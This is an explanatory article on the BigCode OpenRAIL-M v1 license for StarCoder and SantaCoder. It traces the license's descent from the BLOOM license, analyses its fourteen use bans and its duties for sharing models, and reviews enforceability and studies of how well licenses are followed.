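# The BigCode OpenRAIL-M License for SantaCoder and StarCoder

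## What is the BigCode OpenRAIL-M license, and where did it come from?

The BigCode OpenRAIL-M v1 License Agreement (v1 for short) is the license under which the BigCode project released StarCoder, a language model that writes code, on May 4, 2023. It lets anyone use, change and sell the model free of charge, but prohibits fourteen listed kinds of use, including making malware. It is the fourth in a series of closely related licenses that began in May 2022 with the license for BLOOM, a general-purpose language model with 176 billion parameters.

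BigCode is led by Hugging Face, which runs a large public site for sharing AI models, and ServiceNow, which makes business software. They announced the project on September 26, 2022, aiming to match Codex, a code model that OpenAI offered only as an online service. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries et al., 2023) describes two rounds of work. The first ended on December 22, 2022 with SantaCoder, a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on Java, JavaScript and Python. The second produced StarCoder, which has 15.5 billion parameters. BigCode first trained a base model on one trillion tokens (fragments of text) covering more than 80 programming languages, then trained it further on 35 billion tokens of Python. On a range of coding benchmarks, the StarCoder models matched or beat code-cushman-001, the OpenAI service that BigCode used for comparison.

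Unlike OpenAI, BigCode released the model itself, so people can download it and run it on their own machines, where BigCode can't see how they use it. As BigCode notes in its FAQ on the license, the model has no built-in way to restrict users; someone can cut off access remotely only if they host the model behind an online interface and can revoke a user's key. BigCode therefore has to rely mostly on the license for any control over later uses.

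### Why weights have a license of their own

People download a file of weights, also known as parameters. These are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. SantaCoder's weights take up 4.6 gigabytes on BigCode's *santacoder* page at Hugging Face. The source code is separate and lays out the model's architecture, meaning the order in which a computer combines the weights with the user's text. The training data is also separate, and a developer can publish any one of the three while withholding the others.

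Open source licenses were developed for programs, and the RAIL Initiative, a volunteer group founded in 2019 to promote limits on the use of AI, holds that they cover source and binary code but not models or data. Many developers use them for models anyway. The Critical Science Reading Group, in *Responsible AI licenses (RAIL)* (2025), counted 288,171 models on Hugging Face under Apache 2.0, a common permissive license. So the lack of a suitable open source license cannot be the whole reason for writing a new one. The larger reason was that BigCode, like BigScience before it, wanted to forbid certain uses, which open source licenses do not do.

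An OpenRAIL-M is a type of Responsible AI License, or RAIL. The RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* defines a RAIL as a license that forbids some uses of an AI artifact and requires anyone who passes on the artifact, or anything derived from it, to keep at least those bans. A letter at the end of the name shows what the bans apply to: D for data, A for an application, M for a model, and S for source code. "Open" means that the licensor charges nothing and lets others relicense the artifact as they choose, as long as they keep the bans. An OpenRAIL-M therefore allows free reuse of a model, including commercial reuse, except for the banned uses. BigCode acknowledges that the license does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

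In v1, BigCode defines the model as the learned weights and parameters, including checkpoints (copies saved during training) and optimizer states (values a training program keeps so that it can resume). StarCoder's source code is licensed under Apache 2.0 instead. The license also doesn't cover the data, which comes from The Stack, BigCode's 6.4-terabyte collection of permissively licensed code from GitHub. Anyone who downloads The Stack agrees to follow the licenses of the original code and to update their copy to the latest usable version. The model card, which describes the model's training, performance and limits, isn't licensed under v1 either, but people who share the model have to keep it.

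### Four licenses in twelve months

BigScience, the research collaboration that built BLOOM, inspired BigCode. Its BLOOM license, dated May 19, 2022 (BigScience, 2022), banned certain uses of the model but not of the code, because the project had received that code under standard open source terms. The RAIL Initiative helped write the license and describes it as the first open license made specifically for a machine learning model. Earlier RAILs covered source code and end-user software.

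The BLOOM license was written only for BLOOM, and its name caused confusion. People kept asking whether they could redistribute the model and their own modified versions of it, which they could. According to the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, the word "RAIL" did not convey free access, especially after Meta released its OPT-175 and SEER models under licenses that also qualified as RAILs but allowed research use only. The prefix "Open" was meant to mark the difference. On August 18, 2022, BigScience (2022) issued BigScience OpenRAIL-M, a version for any machine learning model. The text hardly changed, apart from wording such as "information and/or content", which the drafters added so that the terms would also suit models that generate images. CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, the license of the image generator Stable Diffusion, has the same origins.

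BigCode had not finished writing its license when it released SantaCoder on December 22, 2022, so it used the *CodeML Open RAIL-M v0.1 License* (2022), dated the same day. In the accompanying FAQ, *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, BigCode describes this license as an interim version of one planned for March 2023. BigCode adapted it from BigScience OpenRAIL-M with four changes: it rewrote the preamble for code models, removed source code from the license, removed a duty to try to use the latest version of the model, and added the ban on malware.

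The finished license, released with StarCoder on May 4, 2023, was a much heavier revision. BigCode rewrote the paragraphs on use and sharing, revised the definitions of a modified model and of sharing, added definitions of harm and documentation, and distinguished more clearly between the rights the license grants and the conditions it attaches. The FAQ for v1 compares the license with BigScience OpenRAIL-M rather than with the interim text, so it lists the malware ban and the end of the updating duty among the changes, though both date from December 2022.

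SantaCoder has since moved to v1. The day before SantaCoder's release, the license tag on BigCode's *santacoder* (2022) page changed from "other" to the general label "openrail". Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face, one of BigCode's two leaders, later replaced that label with "bigcode-openrail-m", and in the next edit BigCode named v1 in the page's license section. The switch happened between about the middle and the autumn of 2023, judging by the edits before and after it. Anyone who obtained SantaCoder before then did so under the interim license and can presumably keep relying on those terms, since BigCode made its grants irrevocable.

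### What v1 grants, and what changed since BLOOM

Under v1, each contributor to the model gives the user two licenses. The copyright license lets the user reproduce, display, sublicense and distribute the model and modified versions of it. The patent license lets the user make, use, sell and import the model, but covers only patents that the contributor's own contribution would necessarily infringe. Both are worldwide, perpetual and royalty-free, and the user may sell what they make. BigCode claims no rights in the code that StarCoder generates, but other people may have rights in it if the model reproduces a passage from an existing repository. BigCode built a search tool so that users could check for such passages.

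Much of this wording comes straight from the BLOOM license, but BigCode dropped the word "irrevocable", which described the grants in all three earlier licenses. The grants are still perpetual, and nothing in v1 gives BigCode a general power to revoke them, but users no longer have an express promise that it never will. BigCode does not mention the deletion in its list of changes. The deletion is consistent with the rest of the redraft, because paragraph 4 of v1 makes compliance with the bans "a condition to the grants", and a right that depends on the user's conduct fits poorly with a promise never to withdraw it.

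The clause on patent suits also became harsher in v1. Suppose a company builds a product on StarCoder and then sues a competitor, alleging that StarCoder infringes one of its patents. Under the BLOOM wording, the company would lose its patent licenses for the model but keep its copyright license. Under v1, it loses "any rights" to the model from the day it files, including the right to copy and distribute the weights. The clause applies only to suits over the model or a contribution to it, but a company that depends on StarCoder now risks far more by filing one. The patent license also became slightly narrower, since the interim license extended it to derivatives of the model and v1 limits it to the model alone.

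A third change benefited users by removing a duty in BLOOM's license to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the model. The RAIL Initiative explains that BigScience intended the clause for emergencies, in which a model fails badly and the licensor releases a repaired one. Some people in the field objected that the clause could be read as requiring users to bear the cost of every update, even an update to a worse model. BigCode dropped the duty in the interim license but kept the licensor's right to update the model electronically and to modify its output. BigCode removed that right too in v1, leaving the licensor only a right to restrict use that breaks the license.

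| License | Date | Source code included in the grants | Grants "irrevocable" | What a patent suit over the model ends | Duty to try to use the latest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM license | May 19, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Patent licenses | Yes |
| BigScience OpenRAIL-M | August 18, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Patent licenses | Yes |
| Interim license | December 22, 2022 | No | Yes | Patent licenses | No |
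| v1 | May 4, 2023 | No | No | All rights to the model | No |

It is unsettled whether copyright protects a model's weights, since no person writes them. The drafters of the interim license seem to have worried about this, because they provided that the conditions of use would apply even if the section on intellectual property proved unenforceable. In v1, BigCode relied on contract law instead. Paragraph 13 describes the document as both a license of copyright and patent rights and "an agreement in contract", and users have to accept it before they can get the model from BigCode. If a court found no copyright in StarCoder's weights, BigCode could still invoke the contract, at least against the people who had agreed to it.

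### Who wrote it, and how many models carry it

BigCode credits thirteen co-authors for the license: Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, Jennifer Robinson, Luis Villa, Danish Contractor, Jenny Lee, Thierry Paul, Sean Hughes, Leandro von Werra, Harm de Vries, Huu Nguyen, Yacine Jernite, David Lansky and Chris Akiki. Hughes and colleagues record that Hugging Face and ServiceNow both committed legal resources to the project. Muñoz Ferrandis, Contractor and Lee had also worked on the earlier BigScience OpenRAIL-M license.

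In its FAQ, BigCode explains why it should have a say in what others may do with a model. It answers that a model's creators think about how others could use their work, and should do as much as they can to prevent harm while still releasing it openly, especially where a use does not suit what the model can do. BigCode thus bases its restrictions on the creators' responsibility, whereas BigScience had relied on its community's values, set out in an Ethical Charter, while stating in the BLOOM license that it did not aim to impose those values on users. BigCode's v1 license has no such charter behind it. BigCode concedes that its list of banned uses omits some harmful ones, and it invites comments on the wording.

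Other developers can use v1 for their own models. BigCode wrote it to suit any machine learning model and published the text under CC-BY-4.0, a Creative Commons license that permits reuse with credit. BigCode kept v1 for StarCoder2, the family of models that followed StarCoder in February 2024. Few other models use it. The Critical Science Reading Group found that 1,431 of the 1,785,408 models on Hugging Face carried the v1 tag on June 12, 2025, fewer than one in a thousand, while 28,613 carried the tag for CreativeML OpenRAIL-M.

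These counts are rough because uploaders chose the labels themselves. Another 37,240 models had only the general OpenRAIL tag, which does not specify the exact license, so some of them may use v1. The figure of 1,431 probably also overstates how many developers chose v1 on its merits, because anyone who fine-tunes StarCoder has to keep its bans, and the simplest way to do that is to keep the license.

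## Which uses does it forbid, and how do the bans differ from BLOOM's?

The bans are in Attachment A, a list of fourteen items lettered (a) to (n) at the end of v1. BigCode took thirteen of them from the BLOOM license, reworded most of those, and added one on malware. Ten of the inherited bans now forbid less than they did for BLOOM.

BigCode defines "use" broadly in v1 to include generating code with the model, training it further, and evaluating it. The bans also cover the output, because the user agrees in paragraph 6 not to use the output in ways that breach the license.

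### The fourteen bans

Ban (a) forbids any use that breaks the law. Five bans protect people from mistreatment. They cover exploiting or harming minors (b), defamation and harassment (g), discrimination based on social behavior or personality (j), exploiting the weaknesses of a vulnerable group (k), and discrimination based on legally protected characteristics (l). Another five concern content: malware (c), harmful false information (d), personal information (e), undisclosed machine-generated material (f), and impersonation (h). The other three limit how far people may rely on the model for automated decisions about legal rights and obligations (i), medical advice (m), and automated decisions in courts, policing, immigration and asylum (n). Neither v1 nor the BLOOM license bans military use.

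BigCode's FAQ comments on six of the bans, (a), (c), (d), (f), (h) and (i), as the ones that apply directly to a code model. For both false information and impersonation, it gives the example of generating code and crediting it to someone who did not write it, without that person's knowledge. For automated decisions, the example is having the model write and activate a smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement by itself, without disclosing that a model did so.

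BigCode kept the other eight because anyone could retrain the openly released model for more general tasks. StarCoder can also do some general tasks without retraining. In the technical report *StarCoder*, Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023) tested the base model on nine reasoning tasks, including law school admission questions and math word problems. On average, it ranked above every other model with public weights in the comparison, including BLOOM, which is eleven times larger. Its scores were often low (8.4% on one set of math problems), but a model that can attempt such questions can also write a defamatory post or give medical advice.

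The ban on personal information arguably belongs with the six. Public code contains names, email addresses and passwords. Li and colleagues tried to remove these from the training data, but they warn that StarCoder may still reproduce some.

Much of what the other bans cover is illegal in many places, so ban (a) already covers it there. BigCode says people will use the model all over the world, and some countries have no laws against some of the listed harms, so the contract sets the same minimum everywhere.

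### The malware ban

Ban (c) forbids using the model to generate or spread malware, including ransomware, or anything else meant to harm electronic systems. Its wording is almost the same as in the interim license.

The training data is the reason for ban (c). Li and colleagues report that a scanner on Hugging Face flagged 654 files in The Stack as unsafe. BigCode removed them before training StarCoder, but other malicious files may have escaped detection, and the model might be able to write malware in any case. Hughes and colleagues also cite a 2022 hazard analysis of code models, which listed both malware and code with accidental security flaws as dangers. The license addresses only malware. A developer who publishes an insecure program written by StarCoder does not break ban (c) unless they meant it to do damage, no matter how much damage it does.

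That limit comes partly from how BigCode reads the word "malware", which v1 does not define. The FAQ refers to the definition used by NIST, the US standards institute, and says that it "already includes the intent of harm". NIST has published several definitions. One, in *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2013), describes malware as a program "covertly inserted into another program with the intent to destroy data" or otherwise compromise the victim's system. On this reading, a security tester who uses StarCoder to write an attack on a client's network, with the client's permission, does not produce malware, because nothing is covert and nobody intends harm.

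BigCode gives the example of someone who fine-tunes one of its models on known malicious source code, or on indicators of compromise (traces that an attack leaves on a computer), to automate the production of malware. Fine-tuning is itself a use of the model, so that person breaches the license before the new model generates any code. The purpose of the training distinguishes this case from that of an antivirus company that trains on the same files to build a detector.

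It is unclear whether the license permits some defensive work. A researcher who generates working ransomware to test a detector does not intend harm, but most programmers would still call the result malware. The NIST definition appears only in the FAQ, and v1 mentions neither the definition nor the FAQ. BigCode's legal and ethics working group was itself cautious about malicious code and, according to Li and colleagues, decided not to release what it had found, even though security researchers might have learned from it.

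Similar bans are now common in other licenses. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, studied 308 licenses made with an online RAIL generator and found that clauses on deception, lawbreaking and malware appeared most often. But the generator made ten of its 25 clauses compulsory, so the counts only partly reflect what people chose.

### The disclosure ban

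Ban (f) is the one an ordinary programmer is most likely to break. It forbids generating or disseminating information and placing it "in any public context" without "expressly and intelligibly disclaiming" (meaning disclosing) that a machine generated it. The license's examples are images, code, posts and articles.

Suppose a developer asks StarCoder for a function that converts dates between time zones, then publishes it in a public GitHub repository without mentioning the model. This breaches (f) as worded, even if the function is harmless and the developer did not intend to mislead anyone, because (f) contains no condition about harm or purpose.

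A comment above the function or a line in the project's documentation would probably be enough to comply. The license doesn't specify where the notice should go, or whether it is still needed after the developer has rewritten half of the function. v1 would not require a notice in a private repository until the developer made it public. The BLOOM license had no such exception, since its version of the ban applied "in any context".

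The FAQ first states a stricter rule than the license on whether users must disclose that a model generated their code snippets. It says that nobody may generate or distribute code without disclosure, in public or not. BigCode then gives one example of what this means in practice, a company that builds a coding assistant on the model and sells it as an online service. The company must make clear to the assistant's users that a model generates the code. BigCode does not say what those users must do when they publish the code.

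The text and the example therefore concern different people. (f) plainly covers the repository, but it is uncertain whether it covers the case in the FAQ, because a suggestion on one programmer's screen is not obviously in a "public context". The OECD's *BigCode OpenRAIL-M License Agreement*, an entry in its catalogue of AI tools, also mentions disclosure "to users". That is weak support for the narrower reading, because the OECD does not vet the entries and the wording may well be BigCode's own.

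The clause's history helps explain the mismatch. In the BLOOM license it covered text, with articles, tweets and chatbots as examples. BigScience OpenRAIL-M added the word "code" a month before BigCode announced its project. BigCode inherited a clause against passing off machine-written posts as human, in which code was one example among several, and applied it to a model whose main output is code. The FAQ would make it awkward for BigCode to pursue the developer with the date function, but the developer accepted the license, not the FAQ, and can remove the doubt by adding a one-line notice.

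### How the inherited bans changed

The table compares the BLOOM license with v1. The last column shows whether the interim license of December 2022 had already made the change.

| Subject (letter in v1) | BLOOM license | v1 | Already in the interim license? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the law (a) | Any use that violates applicable law | Same | No change |
| Minors (b) | Use "for the purpose of" exploiting or harming minors | Same, but "Harming" is a defined term | No |
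| False information (d) | False information spread "with the purpose of harming others" | Adds "and/or content"; "Harming" is a defined term | Only "and/or content" |
| Personal information (e) | Information "that can be used to harm an individual" | Only "with the purpose of Harming others" | No |
| Undisclosed machine output (f) | "in any context" | "in any public context" | Yes |
| Defamation and harassment (g) | "To defame, disparage or otherwise harass others" | Adds "intentionally" | No |
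| Impersonation (h) | Impersonating "others" | Impersonating "human beings for purposes of deception" | Partly: only "without their consent" |
| Automated decisions on rights and obligations (i) | All fully automated decisions of this kind | Only without disclosure that a machine made them | No |
| Discrimination by behavior or personality (j) | Use "intended to or which has the effect of" discriminating or harming | Only use "intended to" do so | No |
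| Vulnerable groups (k) | "To exploit any of the vulnerabilities" of a group | Adds "intentionally" | No |
| Discrimination by protected characteristics (l) | Use "intended to or which has the effect of" discriminating | Only use "intended to" do so | No |
| Medical advice (m) | Medical advice and interpretation of results | Only if meant as "a substitute for professional medical advice, diagnosis, or treatment" | No |
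| Justice, policing, immigration and asylum (n) | Producing information for use in these processes | Only "fully automated decision making" in them | No |

BigCode left the bans on lawbreaking, harm to minors and false information about as wide as BLOOM's, or slightly wider. In v1 it defined "Harm" to include physical, psychological, financial and reputational damage, while the BLOOM license had left the word undefined. It narrowed the other ten bans, eight of them only in v1.

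Adding "intentionally" to the ban on exploiting vulnerable groups (k) made little difference, because that ban already applied only to people who acted "in order to" distort someone's behavior. The change to the ban covering justice and policing (n) was large. The BLOOM license listed predicting that a person will commit a crime as an example of a forbidden use. Under v1, a police force may use a model to make such predictions, provided that an officer makes the decision and no other ban applies.

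The rewritten ban on impersonation (h) is narrower than BLOOM's. The interim ban depended on consent, while v1's depends on deception, so v1 is looser in some cases and stricter in others. A parody of a politician made without their consent would have broken the interim license, but it complies with v1 if it deceives nobody. An executive who lets a chatbot pose as them to fool customers could comply with the interim license and still break v1.

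The ban on automated decisions (i) became in effect a duty to disclose them. The ban covers decisions that harm a person's legal rights and decisions that create or change an obligation, but the required notice mentions only obligations, so it is unclear what a company must disclose when an automated decision takes away a right without creating or changing an obligation. Disclosure does not lift the ban in (n), so a fully automated asylum decision remains forbidden even if the applicant knows that a machine made it.

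BigCode doesn't mention any of the ten narrowings in its account of the changes. The only Attachment A change listed in the v1 FAQ is the malware ban, though BigCode describes the list as "several core modifications", which doesn't imply that it is complete. In the FAQ for the interim license, BigCode stated that there were four modifications, and it also left out the addition of the word "public" to the disclosure ban. A developer who relied on either FAQ would think that the inherited bans hadn't changed.

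### From effect to intent

Seven of the ten narrowings make a ban depend more on the user's intent. They affect the bans on personal information, defamation, impersonation, exploiting vulnerable groups and medical advice, and two bans on discrimination. The change is clearest in the discrimination bans, where BigCode deleted the words "which has the effect of" from both.

Suppose an employer fine-tunes StarCoder to rank job applicants and, without the employer's intent or knowledge, the tool scores women lower than equally qualified men. The employer would breach the BLOOM license, because the use has the effect of discriminating. Under v1, the bans on discrimination don't apply. Ban (a) still applies if local law prohibits discriminatory effects, but BigCode said it included other bans because some countries lack such laws. The deletion matters most in those countries.

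The argument for the change is that honest users can know their own purposes but can't foresee every effect of a model. When Li and colleagues tested StarCoder's base model on pairs of sentence completions, it picked the stereotyped one 55.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. That was better than the two models they compared it with, but it still means that almost any large deployment could have some discriminatory effect. Since v1 makes compliance a condition of the right to use the model, a company could have lost that right over a bias it had never noticed if v1 had kept BLOOM's wording. Li and colleagues describe v1 as "more commercially viable" for companies, which may be why BigCode narrowed the bans, although neither the paper nor the FAQ connects the two.

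McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped draft v1, argued in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* that responsible AI licenses need standard terms to avoid confusing users or weakening the licenses' impact. In its FAQ, BigCode acknowledges the related difficulty of writing bans that are neither too generic nor so narrow that they miss harmful cases.

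The objection is that a person can suffer the same harm whether or not anyone intended it. The women whom the employer's tool ranks too low lose the same jobs either way. Intent is also harder to prove than effect, because an outsider can measure a tool's scores but would usually need internal documents or testimony to show why a company built it. A notice telling patients to consult a doctor might take a medical advice app outside the ban, even if most patients ignore it.

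An intent test is also in tension with BigCode's own reasons for the bans. According to the FAQ, some of them address cases in which a code model could do harm through "the intent of the user or the technical limitations of the model". An intent test covers the first but mostly misses the second, since a model's limitations cause harm that nobody intended. BigScience had stated in the BLOOM license that some of the bans were based on the model's documented limitations. BigCode's preamble to v1 says only that the bans are there "to prevent misuse of the Model". BigCode also removed a sentence that had made users accountable for their output "and its subsequent uses".

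Two of v1's drafters, Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis and Yacine Jernite, co-wrote *Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023), which notes that moral responsibility looks different depending on whether one examines a person's intentions or the consequences of their actions. The paper does not say which a license should use.

The arguments for clarity are strongest for a user who could not have known about the harm, and much weaker for an employer who learns that the tool marks women down and keeps using it. Because v1 does not define intent, it is unclear whether that employer is using a tool "intended to discriminate" or merely tolerating a side effect. A ban on knowingly discriminatory use would have covered the employer without penalizing users for effects they could not have discovered.

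## What must people do when they share the model or its code, and do they do it?

People may share StarCoder, or a modified version of it, under a license of their choice, as long as they keep the use restrictions and pass on certain documents. BigCode's FAQ explains these duties through its example of the coding-assistant company, which fine-tunes the model and offers the assistant online. The company's customers never receive the weights, but it must still meet the conditions for sharing because BigCode defined "Share" in v1 to include providing the model as a hosted service.

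### What the company must pass on

Under paragraph 5.1, the company can pass on the bans in two ways. It can copy Attachment A into its terms of service, along with paragraph 4, in which users agree to obey the bans. Or it can write "a similar set of restrictions" that serves the same purpose. BigCode expects a company to prefer its own wording if its contracts already contain comparable clauses. Such a company may also put the bans in its product documentation and require customers to follow it.

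The company may not weaken the bans, but v1 sets no standard for how closely the new wording must match the original. If the company's standard contract forbids only unlawful and harmful uses, it would ban malware but not publishing harmless machine-written code without disclosing that a machine wrote it, so the company would need to add at least one clause.

Under paragraph 5.2, the company must also give recipients a copy of v1, keep all copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices, and keep the model card. Because it changed the model, it must document the changes in a card "of the same or better quality". BigCode interprets this as a card with the same sections as StarCoder's, similar accuracy, and a description of the fine-tuning. A technical specification or a paper can be used instead of a card.

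Minotaur 15B is an example of what compliance can look like several steps away from BigCode. OpenAccess AI Collective fine-tuned it from StarCoderPlus, a version of StarCoder with extra training on English text. Another developer, TheBloke, then compressed it to run on ordinary processors. The page for the compressed version, *OpenAccess AI Collective's Minotaur 15B GGML*, keeps the v1 label, the wording of a prompt to accept the license, and the model cards of both earlier models. It links to v1 instead of reproducing it, and v1 doesn't specify whether a link counts as "a copy".

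### How the BLOOM terms differed

BigScience had also let people add their own license terms to BLOOM, but it was stricter about the bans and less demanding about documentation.

| Duty when sharing | BLOOM license | v1 |
|---|---|---|
| Use bans | Include the same bans as an "enforceable provision" | Include the same bans, or similar ones with the same purpose |
| Copy of the license | Yes | Yes |
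| Record of changes | Prominent notices on modified files | Documentation of the changes |
| Model card | No duty | Keep it, and match its quality for a modified model |
| Copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices | Keep those that still apply | Keep all |

BigCode loosened the rule on bans for commercial reasons, according to the OECD catalogue entry *Using BigCode Open & Responsible AI License* (2023). Company lawyers might struggle to match BigScience's wording to restrictions in their other contracts, and having to include the same bans could force them to rewrite those contracts. BigCode's license task force tested some clauses against real commercial contracts to find such problems. It modeled the documentation duty on open source licenses that require a copy of the license to accompany the source code. It also expected the EU's AI Act to require documentation for language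 models.

The redraft may have left a gap when the model is passed on more than once. In the BLOOM license, paragraph 5 contained both the bans and a duty to make one's own users comply with paragraph 5, so each recipient had to pass on both. In v1, the company has to include paragraph 4 and the bans in its terms, but not paragraph 5, which contains the duty to pass them on. A customer who receives the company's modified weights under those terms could argue that they may share the weights without any bans. The company could reply that v1 allows sublicensing only "under the terms herein", and that the customer received a copy of v1. BigCode clearly intended the bans to continue, since the FAQ applies them to any modified version, but keeping BigScience's sentence would have been safer.

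### When another model counts as a modification

These duties cover the original model and any "Modification of the Model". That term includes fine-tuned and compressed versions, as well as any other model "created or initialized by transfer of patterns" from StarCoder's weights, parameters, activations (the values it computes while running) or output. A model can therefore count as a modification even if it contains none of StarCoder's weights.

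Suppose a developer has StarCoder write 100,000 short programs and trains a new model on them to detect bugs. In its FAQ, BigCode lists a model trained on synthetic data from StarCoder as a modification, so the developer must pass on the license's use restrictions with the bug detector. BigCode removed a condition in BLOOM's license, which covered training on synthetic data only if the purpose was to make the new model "perform similarly" to the original. Under BLOOM's license, the developer probably wouldn't have had to pass on the restrictions, because a bug detector does a different job from the original model.

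The license is less clear about StarCoder output that enters training data by accident. A laboratory that trains on public GitHub code will probably collect some programs that StarCoder wrote. Read literally, the definition might cover the laboratory's model, but the FAQ describes a deliberate method of generating training data. The laboratory may also never have accepted v1. Paragraph 5 covers only the sharing of models, so it doesn't require people who publish StarCoder's output to attach the bans. The developer in the example could publish the 100,000 programs as a dataset, and someone else could train on them without accepting the license.

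In its FAQ, BigCode also stretches the definition of a modification to include the whole coding assistant. The fine-tuned model inside the assistant is a modification, but the definition covers changes to the model and also other models, not the software around them. Li and colleagues likewise write that the restrictions extend to applications using the model. Under the contract they are at least partly right, because running StarCoder inside an application is a use of the model and the bans apply to every use. But that doesn't mean the application's own source code needs a license with use bans.

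### Credit for code that the model reproduces

The only notices v1 requires the company to keep are those on the model. But when StarCoder reproduces a passage of its training code, the license of that code may require anyone who copies it to name its author, and BigCode can't waive this requirement. A programmer who omits the credit may infringe the author's copyright and could then also breach v1, which forbids unlawful uses.

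BigCode provides a quick check and a slower search for tracing such passages. Li and colleagues built the quick check by storing 50-character strings from the training data in a Bloom filter, a compact table that shows whether a string probably occurred in the data but doesn't keep the text. The filter takes up 26 gigabytes, about 3% of the size of the data. If it finds a match, the programmer can use the search index, which ranks training files by their similarity to the generated code and leads to the source file and repository. The index also records each file's license.

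Both tools cover only the code that BigCode used for training. The quick check can give false alarms, and it misses passages that are too short. It relies on exact matches, so it can presumably also miss a copied function if the model has renamed its variables. Neither tool separates a distinctive algorithm from the standard opening lines that appear in thousands of programs, so the programmer has to decide whether a match deserves credit.

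The tools matter much more because BigCode trained on some code that requires credit. *The Stack* (Kocetkov, Li and colleagues, 2022) lists the 193 licenses that BigCode accepted for version 1.1 of the dataset. The list begins with MIT and Apache 2.0, both of which require people to keep copyright notices. It also includes CC-BY-4.0, whose main condition is credit, and the Attribution Assurance License. This contradicts the project's governance card, in which Hughes and colleagues state that they "chose to only keep licenses without an attribution clause" because a code model can't reliably credit its sources.

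The list includes BSD-4-Clause, which is known for requiring credit in advertisements, so the card probably didn't mean only licenses with unusually heavy demands like that one. The card also tells people who download The Stack to obey attribution clauses "when required", which would be pointless if there were none.

A dataset limited to code that requires no credit would have been far smaller. Of the 20 licenses Kocetkov and colleagues detected most often, only the Unlicense and CC0 require no credit. Together they covered 0.67 million repositories, compared with 13.16 million under MIT. StarCoder was trained on version 1.2 of The Stack, for which Hughes and colleagues cite the same outside list of permissive licenses. Programmers should therefore assume that a long passage copied from the training data needs credit.

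### Who can enforce the terms

In January 2023, four months before v1 appeared, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell criticized the enforcement terms of BigScience OpenRAIL-M in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*. The license required developers to include the bans as an "enforceable provision" but didn't specify who could enforce them. Mitchell imagined that BigScience released a model, another company improved it, and someone used the improved version to harass him online. He asked whether he or BigScience could sue the harasser, whether the company had to sue, and whether BigScience could sue the company if it didn't.

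Mitchell could not answer these questions from the text. He also noted that under the license, developers had to "require" their users to comply, and that the word "agree" would have been a clearer sign of a contract. He suggested that a stronger license could require developers to enforce their terms and report suspected violations, and could let victims of misuse sue.

BigCode addressed some of this in v1. Users now "agree" not to break the bans, and because v1 is also a contract, the licensor can sue a direct user for breach. Compliance is a condition of the license, so someone who breaks a ban is using the model without permission. If copyright protects the weights, the licensor could also sue for infringement. Where the licensor hosts the model, paragraph 7 lets it cut off violators' access.

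Mitchell's harder questions remain open. The word "enforceable" is gone, but v1 doesn't oblige the coding-assistant company to act against a customer who breaks the bans. BigCode isn't a party to the customer's contract with the company. A copyright claim by BigCode would probably fail too, because the customer of an online service never copies the weights. v1 gives victims no express right to sue. It also doesn't name the licensor, so it is unclear whether Hugging Face, ServiceNow or someone else would bring a case.

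The copyright claim is doubtful even against people who download the weights. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that weights are probably not copyrightable in the United States, because courts could treat them as purely functional. *Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026) describes weights as fitting neither copyright law, which protects expressive works, nor patent law, which protects inventions.

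BigCode's fallback, the contract, also has limits. If someone posts StarCoder's weights on another site without an acceptance prompt, people who download them there may not have agreed to any terms. Henderson and Lemley add that some US courts refuse to enforce contract terms that forbid copying material that copyright doesn't protect. This is less of a threat to v1 than to some other AI licenses, since v1 permits copying and restricts how people use the model. Henderson and Lemley also consider responsible-use terms more likely to survive in court than bans on building competing models, and v1 has no such ban. They still expect most responsible-use terms to face "an uphill battle".

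No court has settled the matter. Henderson and Lemley found that, by December 2024, no developer of an AI model had sued for damages or an injunction over its terms of use, although some had suspended accounts. They considered Stable Diffusion a perfect test case because people had openly violated its license by using it to make sexual images of others without consent. The San Francisco City Attorney sued operators of websites that used modified open models to make such images, but under California's law on unfair business practices, which does not depend on a license. No one appears to have sued over v1 since then.

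### What the audits measured

There are no court cases, so most of the evidence on compliance comes from studies of license labels. In a 2025 study of 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, McDuff and colleagues reported that 12.1% carried licenses with use bans. That percentage must refer to the roughly 650,000 models that had any license, because the study also reports that 61.5% had open source licenses, and only about 38% of all models had a license. So about one model in twenty carried use bans. The figure includes models under Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma licenses, and it measures how many developers adopt bans rather than whether users obey them. McDuff and colleagues call the tools for tracking adherence "severely lacking".

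Two audits from Queen's University in Canada examined whether model licenses carry over to the applications that use the models. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub for Python programs that mentioned any of 9,112 popular models. They analyzed the code to confirm that each program ran the model, then compared the model's license with the repository's. Of 362,424 links between a model and a repository, they flagged 128,568, or 35.5%, as license conflicts. In 84.9% of these conflicts, a repository under a permissive license used a model under an AI license.

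That result depends heavily on Jewitt and colleagues' treatment of AI licenses as requiring every application to include the original terms. When they applied two existing sets of compatibility rules, which lacked this requirement, the share of conflicts fell to 1.1% and 3.2%.

The later audit, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. AI licenses were kept in only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. In one example, 314 of the 321 applications that used StarCoder and had a known license did not carry an AI license label. The audit concludes that no record of the license's prohibitions survives in those 314. But it compared only license labels, not the full legal terms, so some developers may have mentioned the prohibitions elsewhere.

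A missing label doesn't prove a breach either. For example, a developer might publish a small program under the MIT license. The program contains no weights, only an instruction to download StarCoder from Hugging Face, where each user has to accept v1. The developer has arguably not shared the model, and the MIT label correctly describes the developer's own code, but both audits would count this as a lost license. If the developer instead ran StarCoder as an online service, v1 would require the bans, but they would belong in the terms of service, which neither audit checked.

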